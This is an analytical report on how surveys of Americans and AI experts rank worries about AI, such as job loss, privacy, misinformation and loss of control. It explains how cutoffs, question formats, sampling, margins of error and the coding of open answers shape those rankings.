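# Public worry about job loss, privacy and other risks of AI: how surveys rank the concerns and what drives the ranking

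## How a survey turns worry about AI into a ranking

In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans which of twenty possible harms from artificial intelligence worried them, and job loss came first. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that job loss ranked sixth of seven such harms when Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 Americans in August 2024.

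Universities, polling firms, governments, think tanks and companies have surveyed the public about AI for more than a decade. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) draw on a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. They conclude that nobody can yet say with confidence how people weigh one AI risk against another, because pollsters name different harms, word their questions differently and ask about different time periods. The gap between first place and sixth may partly reflect a real change in opinion between 2024 and 2025, and may partly come from pollsters' choices about what to call the technology, which harms to name, what kind of answer to allow, whom to ask and whom to count as worried. All of these surveys measure what people say they fear, not how likely the harms are.

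### "Machine learning" and "AI"

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn tasks from examples and data. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) contrasts it with older programming, in which a person writes out the solution step by step. To filter junk mail the older way, a programmer lists suspicious words. With machine learning, the programmer supplies thousands of sorted messages and an algorithm finds the patterns that distinguish junk. The term "AI" also includes systems that follow hand-written rules, but most of what people now call AI, including chatbots, is built with machine learning.

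Few people knew the term "machine learning" when researchers first asked about it. In early 2016 the polling firm Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people across the UK for the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences. Only 9% recognised the term, according to the Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017), although 76% had heard of computers that recognise speech and answer questions. "AI" is far better known. By June 2025, 95% of US adults had heard at least a little about it, according to a Pew survey reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). That familiarity is a good reason to ask about "AI", and most questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues use concern AI in general. The practical difference between asking about "AI" and asking about "machine learning" is small. Pew has introduced AI to its respondents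 as something "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", which is close to a definition of machine learning.

The terms are still not interchangeable. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, that varied only the name for a decision-making system. The name changed people's views of how complex the system was and how they evaluated it, including how far they trusted it. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe a similar test in *Appendix C* to their report on a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. They gave each respondent one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten applications used it. Answers differed by term for nine of the ten. But naming AI, robots or both made no detectable difference to answers about whether the technology needs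 careful management. The name seems to affect what people picture more reliably than what they want done about it, and a figure for worry about "robots" or "automation" cannot go directly into a ranking of worries about AI.

### What each concern covers

A concern item is one named harm in a survey, such as "AI leading to job loss". Seven concerns recur often enough to compare.

Job loss means that AI eliminates paid work. A survey question may ask about jobs across the country or the respondent's own job, and people are often less worried about their own, as Dreksler and colleagues note. Bias means that AI systems treat some groups unfairly, for instance when an employer uses them to screen job applications. Misinformation means false information that reaches people through AI, whether the system made an error or somebody set out to deceive. Impersonation, a related concern, means using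 AI to copy another person's face, voice or identity. Some pollsters ask about misinformation and impersonation separately, and this report combines them only where a survey does.

Dependence on AI is the worry that people will lose the ability to do things for themselves, or the habit of doing them. Anthropic calls it "cognitive dependency", and Kennedy and colleagues asked about people becoming less able to do things on their own.

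Loss of control is the fear that people will be unable to direct or stop AI systems, which at the extreme could threaten human survival. Pollsters also use "control" to mean personal choice, as when 61% of the respondents to Kennedy and colleagues said they wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives. Those respondents were not necessarily worried about AI systems that people cannot stop.

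"Privacy" is the label whose meaning varies most between surveys. McClain and colleagues asked about AI misusing people's personal information. Zhang and Dafoe listed data privacy, surveillance and cyber attacks as three separate items. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2023 poll in which US voters were asked about the use of AI to hack personal data. Someone who doesn't mind targeted advertising may be very afraid of identity theft, and would look unconcerned in one of these surveys and very concerned in another. Below, "privacy concern" covers misuse of data, surveillance and data breaches, with the specific item named where it matters.

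How finely a pollster divides the harms also affects their rank. Splitting privacy into three items divides its support if respondents may pick only one, but not if they rate each item separately. Some researchers merge concerns that others keep apart, as the Royal Society did when it grouped replacement at work and over-reliance on machines under a single theme. A harm missing from the list cannot rank, as with loss of control, which was not among Pew's seven items in 2024.

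### Four ways of asking

In a *rating battery*, respondents rate each of several items on the same scale. For example, a survey might ask, "How worried are you about each of the following: AI taking people's jobs, companies misusing personal data, people losing control of AI? Not at all, somewhat, very or extremely?" A respondent can answer "extremely" for every item. To get a single percentage for each item, the pollster chooses the lowest answer that counts as "concerned". Pew's headline figures include only the top two answers out of five, while Anthropic counted the top four, so even "somewhat worried" was enough.

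A *selection list* asks people to tick the concerns that apply to them, or to pick a fixed number: "Which of these worry you about AI? Choose up to three." When the number of picks is limited, an item's percentage depends on what else is on the list. Anthropic warns that the percentages for hopes and fears in its own survey are not comparable, because respondents chose just three hopes for AI but could flag any number of harms. The harms question combined a selection list with a rating, since people first flagged the harms that concerned them and then rated their worry.

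*Forced choice* asks people to pick between two options, such as "Which worries you more, that AI will take people's jobs or that governments will use it to spy on people?" This produces a preference even from people who worry about neither. A middle answer lets people avoid the choice, and many take it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a 2026 Pew question on whether AI in daily life leaves people more concerned or more excited, where 37% chose the answer in between.

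An *open-ended question*, such as "What, if anything, worries you most about AI?", lets respondents answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories. If someone writes that AI will make children lazy and then take their jobs, and researchers record both concerns, the percentages can add up to more than 100. Researchers again decide how broad to make each category. Kennedy and colleagues used a single category for the erosion of human skills and human connections, whereas Pew's 2024 battery had an item on weaker connections between people and none on lost skills.

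Open answers also depend heavily on salience, or how readily a concern comes to mind, because respondents have to recall a worry rather than recognise it on a list. Someone who would rate data misuse as extremely worrying could still never think to mention it unprompted.

### Who answers, and how exact the percentages are

Whether a percentage describes a whole country depends on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, so everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew does this by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses and inviting the adult with the next birthday in each household to join a standing panel. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. Anthropic used one, run online by the polling firm YouGov.

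Opt-in samples can be badly wrong. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Random recruitment has a weakness too, because most people decline. Kennedy and colleagues report a cumulative response rate of 3%, after accounting for everyone who never joined the panel or later dropped out. Random recruitment is still the sounder starting point, but it is uncommon in this field. Of the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues give a breakdown, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or other adjustments to make an online sample more representative, and 43% used online samples with no such correction.

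Pollsters most often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If graduates make up half of a sample but only 35% of the adult population, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everybody else as 1.3. Quotas address the same problem earlier, by capping how many people from each group can take part. Both methods correct only for traits that the pollster has measured. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could matter a good deal in a survey about AI.

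The margin of error expresses how far a percentage would be likely to vary from one random sample to another. At the usual 95% confidence level, for a share *p* among *n* respondents, it is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a share of 50% in a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The same calculation gives 1.3 points for the 5,410 people in Pew's 2024 survey, but McClain and colleagues report 1.6. Weighting typically causes such a gap, because a sample carries less information when some answers count for more than others. Anthropic reports a margin of only 0.6 points. For an opt-in panel, such a figure leaves out any error due to who signed up, and a larger sample does not remove that error.

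A ranking turns on the gap between two items, which has a margin of its own. Since the same people rate both items, what matters is how many worry about one and not the other. If those shares are *b* and *c*, the margin on the gap is about

1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

If 15% of 5,000 respondents worry only about job loss and 14% only about bias, job loss leads by one point. The margin of error on that lead is 1.5 points even before weighting, so the order may be due to chance in sampling. The situation was roughly the same near the bottom of Pew's 2024 list, where job loss ranked sixth of seven but a single point separated it from the items directly above and below it, so its rank is less certain than it sounds.

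### Three meanings of "top concern"

A harm may be the public's "top concern" because the most people worry about it, because they worry about it most strongly, or because they would put it first if they had to choose. These three measures can give different top concerns even when every respondent is consistent. The table shows how 100 invented people rated three harms and which one they would put first.

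| Harm | Not worried | Somewhat | Very | Extremely | Would put it first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse of personal data | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| Job loss | 30 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 40 |

With a cutoff at "somewhat", misuse of data leads with 90 people, against 70 for job loss and 50 for loss of control. With a cutoff at "very", job loss leads with 55, against 50 and 35 for the other two. When people are asked for a single priority, loss of control leads with 40, although half of the sample is not worried about it at all. These results can all come from consistent answers, because each person can put first a harm that they rated at least as high as the other two.

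Averaging the answers does not settle the ranking either. If the four answers are scored from 0 to 3, misuse of data and job loss tie at 1.55, even though one worry is widespread and mostly mild while the other is narrower and more intense.

The form of the question limits which of these meanings a pollster can measure. Asking people to rate each harm separately can show how many worry and how strongly, but not which harm comes first for someone who marks four of them "extremely." Asking them to pick one harm from a list shows their priority but not how strongly they worry. Open-ended questions show what is on people's minds, which may differ from what they would choose after seeing all the options. Job loss came first in Anthropic's count of people with at least some worry and sixth in Pew's count of people with strong worry. Neither ranking is based on asking people which harm they would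 put first.

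## Surveys that give people a list of concerns

Pew's headline figures include only strong worry, whereas Anthropic counted any worry. If that difference explained why the rankings differ, job loss would rank higher on Pew's list with a lower cutoff. Readers can test this by re-ranking the seven concerns at a different cutoff, because Pew Research Center publishes the full spread of answers from August 2024.

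### Pew's seven concerns, ranked four ways

Pew asked its 5,410 respondents how concerned they were about seven things, each on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". It shuffled the items for each person. People may read the first items more carefully than the last, and shuffling doesn't prevent this, but it spreads the effect evenly over the seven items. Pew also reversed the scale for some people, to guard against the chance that respondents may favour the answer they see first.

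The table gives the percentage of the public at three cutoffs, a mean score, and the percentage of AI experts who gave one of the top two answers.

| Concern | Extremely | Extremely or very | At least somewhat | Mean score (1–5) | AI experts: extremely or very |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Use of AI to impersonate people | 49 | 78 | 94 | 4.19 | 65 |
| Misuse of people's personal information | 40 | 70 | 93 | 4.01 | 59 |
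| People getting inaccurate information | 34 | 66 | 92 | 3.92 | 70 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 29 | 58 | 88 | 3.72 | 52 |
| Less connection between people | 30 | 57 | 85 | 3.70 | 37 |
| Job loss | 28 | 56 | 86 | 3.69 | 25 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 29 | 55 | 85 | 3.68 | 55 |

The mean scores come from Pew's percentages, with five points for "extremely", four for "very" and so on down to one for "not at all". For job loss the mean is (28 × 5 + 28 × 4 + 30 × 3 + 10 × 2 + 3 × 1) ÷ 99, or 3.69. The divisor is 99 because 1% gave no answer.

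Lowering the cutoff moves job loss up by at most two places. Job loss ranks seventh by "extremely", sixth by "extremely or very", fifth by "at least somewhat", and sixth by mean score. If Pew had counted its answers as Anthropic did, job loss would have moved up one place. Impersonation, misuse of personal information and inaccurate information rank first, second and third on every measure, and inaccurate information is always at least six points ahead of job loss.

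A low cutoff also narrows the gaps between items. The most and least common worries are 21 points apart at "extremely" and 23 at "extremely or very", but only 9 at "at least somewhat". At that lowest cutoff, at least 85% of Americans count as concerned about each item, and the order depends on how few people dismiss each one. A newspaper could correctly report from the same survey either that 86% of Americans are concerned about AI and job loss or that 28% are extremely concerned.

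### How firm is sixth place?

The last four items are nearly tied, within three percentage points of each other at Pew's own cutoff and within 0.04 of a point in mean score on a five-point scale. Pew rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so more precise percentages could change the order of the means for human connection, job loss and bias.

Pew's margin of error of 1.6 points applies to a single percentage, not to the gap between job loss and bias. If Pew's sample happened to include a slightly larger share of anxious people than the country does, both percentages would be too high, but the gap between them would barely change. The gap depends on how many people are highly concerned about one of the two harms but not the other.

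Pew's published tables do not cross one concern with another, so they don't show how many respondents are highly concerned about exactly one of the two risks. The formula given earlier for a gap still puts some limits on the margin. If worry about job loss were unrelated to worry about bias, about 49% of respondents would be highly concerned about exactly one of them, and the margin on the gap would be 1.9 points, or about 2.2 after allowing for Pew's weighting. If only 29% were, the margin after weighting would be about 1.7 points. For a one-point lead to exceed its own margin, the share would have to fall below roughly 10%. People who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others, but hardly that uniformly.

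Higher up the list, impersonation leads misuse of personal information by eight points, misuse leads inaccurate information by four, and inaccurate information leads the next item by eight. The margin of error on each of these gaps is below three points, even with the least favourable overlap in people's answers. Pew's survey therefore supports a clear first, second and third place, followed by a group of four. Job loss ranked sixth of seven in the sample, but for the US public it would be safer to place it between fourth and seventh.

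The wording of the items probably affected the ranking too. Impersonation and misuse of personal information are clearly wrongs that someone commits against someone else. "Bias in decisions made by AI" is harder to picture, and "AI leading to job loss" doesn't specify how many jobs would be lost or whose. Job loss ranked among the last four even though the published order of questions suggests that respondents were likely to have jobs in mind. Before they reached the list of concerns, they had already said whether AI would mean more or fewer jobs in the country, and then in each of five occupations.

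### What AI experts said about the same seven

Pew asked 1,013 AI experts the same set of questions between August and October 2024. According to the technology news site eWeek, the experts had to work directly on AI and to have been a researcher or presenter at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. Their answers are unweighted, so they describe only the experts who took part. Many of these experts also build AI for a living, which gives them a stake in the answers.

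*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of the experts. This was the largest gap between the two groups on any of the seven items. The public was also considerably more worried about the loss of human connection. Equal shares of both groups were concerned about bias, and the experts were slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information.

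Comparing only the ranks would have missed most of this. The share of people highly concerned about job loss was more than twice as large among the public as among experts, although it ranked sixth for the public and seventh for experts. For bias, the share was 55% in both groups, but it ranked last for the public and fourth for experts.

Pew Research Center found that 39% of the experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. But the experts were at least as likely as the public to expect losses in some occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, 62% of the experts and 33% of the public expected fewer jobs, and for lawyers, 38% of the experts and 23% of the public did.

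The two groups differed much more over AI's effect on the economy as a whole. Among experts, 69% thought AI would be good for the economy, compared with 22% of the public, and 19% thought it would create more jobs than it removed, compared with 5% of the public. An expert who expects truck drivers to lose their jobs but other jobs to replace them could reasonably call job loss only somewhat concerning. Personal prospects may also matter, since 76% of the experts but only 24% of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them. The two explanations can't be separated using Pew's figures.

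McClain and colleagues report that female experts were far more worried than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but that the two groups were about equally worried about job loss and impersonation. Among the public, most differences between men and women were small, but 63% of women were highly worried about losing human connection, compared with 52% of men.

### Two Pew forecasts from 2026

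Pew's published results from 2026 don't repeat the seven ratings, but they include two questions on the same subjects that ask what people expect instead of how concerned they are. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which draws on a February survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% said more secure. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.

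The jobs question asks whether people expect fewer jobs across the country, not how bad they think that would be, while the privacy question asks about their own data. The answers therefore don't show that people have become equally worried about job loss and privacy. In an August 2024 survey that asked about both expectations and concern, 64% expected fewer jobs, 56% were highly concerned about job loss and 86% were at least somewhat concerned. The rise from 64% to 71% is good evidence that more people now expect job losses, but it is unknown whether this has moved job loss above misuse of personal data in a list of concerns like Pew's. A newer list may exist, since Pew Research Center (2026) marks some questions from the June survey as held back.

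### Flagging first, rating second

The cutoff, then, does not explain how job loss can come first. Anthropic also asked its question differently, having respondents flag the harms that concerned them personally before they rated their worry. Job loss worried 64% of respondents, cognitive dependency 56%, and misinformation 52%. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the more common fears. Most respondents were "not worried" about each of the harms outside the top three, although every harm worried at least a quarter of them.

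The flagging step lowers the figures. In a rating battery, people have to answer every item, and someone who has never thought much about a harm can easily settle on "somewhat concerned". With a list to tick, the same person can skip the item and count as not worried. Pew's results at the same low cutoff give a sense of the effect. In Pew's survey, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about job loss, 22 points more than in Anthropic's, and 92% about inaccurate information, 40 points more than Anthropic found for misinformation. The two surveys differ in date, sample and wording, so not all of the gap comes from the flagging. But if even part of it does, flagging lowers some figures more than others, favouring harms that people recognise at once as their own worry over harms that trouble them only when somebody asks. Experiments that vary only the format, discussed later, are a better test.

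The low cutoff, by contrast, probably changes little, because someone who has just ticked job loss as a personal concern is unlikely to choose "not worried" on the five-point scale a moment later. The 64% is therefore close to the share who ticked the box. So the headline ranking shows how widespread each fear is but not how strong, and a different harm might rank first among people who are extremely worried.

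Respondents can read "personally concerned" in two ways. A retired person could select job loss because they worry about other people losing work, or skip it because they have no job to lose. Nearly every adult can select job loss on the first reading, but on the second it applies mainly to workers and their families. Job loss still ranked first, which suggests that many people took the first reading or were thinking of relatives.

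The ranking also depends on which items are on the list. Pew's two leading concerns were impersonation and misuse of personal information. Among the harms that Anthropic names in its results, the nearest equivalents are criminal use and surveillance, and neither worried a majority. Surveillance covers only part of what people fear about their data, so someone whose main worry is that a hacker will obtain their medical records, or that a fraudster will clone their voice, might not think to select it.

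Anthropic's sample is very large because the company wanted figures for individual states. YouGov filled 52 samples, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, with quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. It interviewed people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). This consistency makes it unlikely that a few unusual groups put job loss on top. It does less to rule out an error shared by all the samples, because they all used the same panel and question.

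Anthropic sells AI models, decided what to count as worry, and presented the results alongside its own policy proposals, which is a reason to examine the survey's design closely. The results are not especially flattering to the company, though. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. Anthropic's grouping of the harms is probably the part most open to doubt. The company reports that Americans worry more about misuse of AI than about AI "going rogue", but this comparison depends on how many items represent each category and how alarming they sound.

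### Privacy leads when the question is about government

The same respondents gave a different order when Anthropic asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas of AI. Privacy came first, with 56% wanting the government to have more than a minimal role. Child safety followed at 52% and liability for harm at 49%, and employment was not among the top three.

In the same survey, then, fewer than half of respondents worried about surveillance, but a majority wanted the government to act on privacy. These findings are compatible, partly because "privacy" is broader than "surveillance" and covers data breaches, data sales and scams. People may also choose areas where they can picture what the government would do. It is easier to imagine a law that forbids companies to sell medical records than one that stops people from letting a chatbot do their thinking. And some people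 may want strict privacy rules so that they don't have to worry about privacy. The ranking of fears would therefore understate how much voters want AI legislation to address privacy, and the ranking of areas for government action would be an equally poor guide to what people fear most.

### A rating battery from the same autumn

Opinion may have shifted in the fifteen months between Pew's survey and the start of Anthropic's. *What worries people about AI* (2026), by the survey company Verasight, offers a partial check on this. Verasight published the results in May 2026, but its 1,519 respondents had answered in early September 2025, about eight weeks before Anthropic's fieldwork began. The design was much closer to Pew's, since respondents rated each item separately and there was no flagging step.

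In Verasight's survey, misinformation in AI output came first, with 86% at least somewhat concerned, followed by AI taking jobs at 82%, bias at 81%, and people forming relationships with AI at 67%. In Pew's survey thirteen months earlier, the share at least somewhat concerned was also higher for inaccurate information than for job loss, and slightly higher for job loss than for bias. The gap between misinformation and job loss changed little, from six points in Pew's survey to four in Verasight's.

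In September 2025, when a survey asked people to rate each concern, job loss had not overtaken misinformation or come much closer to it. One would expect it to have done so if growing fear for jobs had been enough to put job loss at the top by November. Within about three months, Americans placed misinformation four points above job loss in one question format and twelve points below it in another, which suggests that question design explains more of the difference than any change of mind.

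Differences between the surveys limit how well their results can be compared. Verasight's four-answer scale lacked Pew's "not too concerned", so people with slight worries had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". Verasight also let respondents say they were unfamiliar with a topic, as 5% did for misinformation. It recruited its panel partly at random, through postal addresses and text messages, and partly through online targeting, so its sampling method falls between Pew's and YouGov's. Its phrase "misinformation in AI output" suggests a chatbot making mistakes, while Anthropic's broader "misinformation" brings to mind people who use AI to deceive. Verasight's list also omitted impersonation and misuse of personal data, so job loss coming second there does not indicate more worry than coming fifth or sixth on Pew's list.

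### Human control and human survival

Pew's list of concerns did not include loss of control. The closest question in the August 2024 survey was how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. Pew found that 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought this extremely or very likely. Two polls from September 2026 cover loss of control more fully.

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, and about eight in ten said the same of protecting US workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, but disagreed over environmental harm and competition with other countries.

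In the AP-NORC poll, job protection and human control tie for first, each with a higher percentage than job loss had in Pew's battery. That comparison is limited because calling a goal important is different from worrying about it, and respondents could call every goal on the list extremely important. The poll also didn't mention any downside to "keeping AI under human control", such as slower progress or higher costs. "Human control" could mean anything from having a person check an AI system's decision on a loan to being able to stop a system that is acting against people's wishes. Still, the result shows that loss of control can rank as high as jobs when a pollster includes it on the list.

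In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The closest comparison with Pew's survey counts everyone who was at least somewhat concerned, and it puts human survival below all seven of Pew's items, where job loss had 86% and the lowest item had 85%. Pew's 56% for job loss is not comparable with the 73% because it leaves out people who were only somewhat concerned. Even the closest comparison is rough, because the polls are two years apart and Quinnipiac's scale has four answers, with "very" at the top. This difference in scale also means that the 38% who chose "very" cannot be compared with either of Pew's stronger categories.

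Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse by humans was the greater worry for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%, while 2% volunteered that neither would cause harm and 12% gave no opinion. A year earlier, Anthropic had also found more worry about misuse by humans using a different kind of question, and the agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. In both polls, a large minority took the opposite view. Quinnipiac's respondents had only two options, so the 52% could include people who fear both about equally, and the result doesn't show whether either worry outranks job loss or privacy.

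### When the same panel rates and then picks

Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people, so the difference might come from the people rather than the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had a single panel of 272 AI experts from 37 countries answer in two ways. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how everyone answered and the reasons given, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks. The panel didn't represent the public, but the study is a useful test of how much the question can change a ranking.

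The experts first rated the severity of each risk by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They considered harm in the next five years, assuming no new safeguards. An expert who put 50 points on level 3, 30 on level 4 and 20 on level 5 would give that risk a score of 3.7. Later, each expert chose the three risks that most concerned them.

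| Place | Average severity (1–5) | Share who picked it among their three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous AI capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralisation (3.47) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous AI capabilities (21.6%) |

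Three of the five risks appear in both columns. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, was close to the top for severity but was not among the first five picks. Neither column includes loss of privacy or the "inequality and unemployment" category, which covers job loss.

Of the cases that Saeri and colleagues single out, overreliance on AI had the largest gap between its two rankings, eighth in the experts' picks and twentieth by severity. They suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not capture. The scale supports the second explanation. It defined harm in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but none covered the loss of skills or judgement. An expert who thinks AI will make people worse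 at thinking could easily express this by picking the item, but could hardly do so with a severity score. A similar worry came second in Anthropic's survey of the public, where respondents also did not have to express it in terms of deaths or financial loss.

The two columns reflect the views of somewhat different groups. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk, whereas everyone could pick from all 24. Part of the difference between the two rankings may therefore arise because the picks include non-specialists. The severity ranking also rests on small differences, with the top five scores within 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale.

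The picks were also widely scattered. If people had chosen their three risks at random from the list of 24, each risk would have got 12.5%, and the leader got little more than twice that. When picks are this scattered, the ranking can easily change with how the researchers divide up the list. Misinformation appears as three separate risks: false information that AI systems produce by accident, deliberate disinformation campaigns, and the loss of a shared sense of reality. Some experts may have picked two of them, so the shares cannot simply be added up, but a single item covering all three would have drawn at least 22% and possibly more than 40%. It could well have replaced weapons and cyberattacks as the experts' top concern.

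## What people say when no list is offered

Pew has twice asked American adults to explain their worries about AI in their own words, in November 2021 and June 2025. Job loss was the most common answer in 2021, at 19%, and tied for fifth in 2025, at 9%. Privacy came second in 2021 and near the bottom in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and opinion may well have shifted. But Pew also changed the question, who answered it, and the categories it sorted answers into.

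### Pew's answers from 2021 and 2025

In 2021 Pew Research Center asked 10,260 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 37% who were more concerned then gave their main reason in their own words. *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that 19% of them wrote about job loss and 16% about surveillance, hacking or digital privacy. One woman in her seventies expected AI to eliminate jobs eventually and asked how people would survive. The three-point lead of job loss over privacy is uncertain, because only about 3,800 people got the question. If none of them mentioned both worries, the margin of error on the lead is also about three points after allowing for weighting.

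In a 2025 Pew survey, 57% of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. The 1,515 of them in a randomly chosen half of the sample then explained why. Kennedy and colleagues report four leading themes: the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), inaccurate information (18%), weak human control over AI (17%), and crime or other misuse (11%). In the full list of categories (Pew Research Center, 2025), job loss came next at 9%, level with distrust of AI or the companies behind it. Privacy and security had 3%. Pew had no category for bias; the closest was inequality, at 2%.

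The table matches the categories from the two years as closely as possible, using the full 2021 list from Pew Research Center (2022). All figures are percentages of the people asked the question.

| What people wrote about | November 2021 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 19 | 9 |
| Privacy | 16 (with surveillance and hacking) | 3 (with security) |
| Loss of human connection or qualities | 12 | 3 to 5 |
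| AI too powerful, or beyond human control | 8 | 17 |
| People misusing AI | 8 | 11 (with scams and hacking) |
| Dependence on AI | 7 | 22 |
| Inaccurate information | 6 (AI failures and mistakes only) | 18 |
| Bias | 2 | no category |
| No answer | 20 | 16 |

Each of these figures is a share of a subgroup, not of all adults. Since 57% of adults rated the risks high and 27% of that group wrote about human abilities and connections, about 15% of all adults did both (0.57 × 0.27). By the same calculation, the share for job loss fell from 7% of all adults in 2021 to 5% in 2025, a much smaller drop than the one from 19% to 9% in the subgroups.

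These converted figures are minimums. Pew did not ask the other 43% of adults in 2025 for a reason, and some of them surely worry about jobs too. It also asked only for the main reason, so people with several worries might have named just one. The roughly 5% of adults who volunteered job loss in 2025 could therefore well be consistent with the 56% who said they were highly concerned about it in Pew's 2024 set of questions.

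The gap is even wider for bias. In the same set of questions, 55% were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI, but only 2% of the worried group in 2021 raised it unprompted. One likely reason is that people need words for a harm before they can write about it. Pollsters who name the harm supply those words and can keep them simple. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she avoids jargon that many respondents would find hard to follow.

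### Why the two surveys do not show a trend

The 2021 question was about AI "in daily life" and the 2025 question was about risks "for society as a whole". The different wording might well bring different risks to mind, such as a phone that listens in on conversations for the first question and children who never learn to write an essay for the second.

Pew also selected the respondents differently. In 2021, it did not ask the follow-up question of the 45% of adults who were equally concerned and excited, however strong their concerns were. In 2025, it asked everyone who rated the risks as high, including the 15% of adults who also rated the benefits as high. Someone who was delighted with AI diagnosis but frightened of mass unemployment could therefore have answered in 2025 but probably not in 2021.

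Even an exact repeat of the 2021 question would now go to a larger group, because Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026. In 2021, the people who gave job loss as their reason made up about 7% of all adults. About 13.5% of the larger group would equal that share, so job loss could fall from 19% to 14% of answers while the share of all adults giving it rose slightly.

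Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. In the published 2021 questions, only a general item about science or technology comes before the one on excitement and concern. The 2025 questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2025) has much more about AI before the open-ended question. Respondents had already said whether they could tell AI-made pictures, video and text from human work, how much control they had over AI in their own lives, and how concerned they were that people would become less able to do things on their own. Those subjects resemble the three most common themes in the open answers: inaccurate information, control, and the erosion of human abilities. None of the earlier AI questions was about jobs or privacy.

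Reading about a subject brings it to mind, so the order of the questions may have raised some themes at the expense of others. The earlier questions only partly match the answers, because the questions about control asked about people's own lives, while about half of the answers about control were about AI taking over. Pew asked everyone the earlier questions, so its results cannot show how large any effect was. Measuring it would take an experiment that randomizes the question order.

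In the other half of the 2025 sample, Pew asked the 421 people who had rated the *benefits* of AI as low for their main reason. The erosion of abilities and connections again came first, at 32%, while 7% named job loss. The theme therefore does not depend on the word "risks". But these people had answered the same earlier questions, so question order may still have affected their answers.

### How researchers sort the answers

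Researchers turn written answers into percentages by coding them. They usually read some of the answers, draw up a list of categories with a rule for each, and then mark every answer with the categories that apply. Pew allowed several categories per answer, so its main categories for 2025 add up to about 129%, including the people who left the box blank.

Pew also combined related categories into broader ones, counting each person once. The 27% for abilities and connections has five parts: dependence on AI, including laziness and thinking less (22%); harm to education, art and artists (4%); becoming less human (3%); loss of social connection (2%); and harm to creativity (1%). These add up to 32% rather than 27%, mainly because some people mentioned more than one.

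When categories are combined, the total falls between the share of the largest one and the sum of them all, as with the misinformation risks in the expert survey. In 2021 Pew counted human connection (12%) and reliance on AI (7%) separately. If it had merged them, as it later did, the combined share would have been between 12% and 19%, and at 19% it would have tied with job loss for first place.

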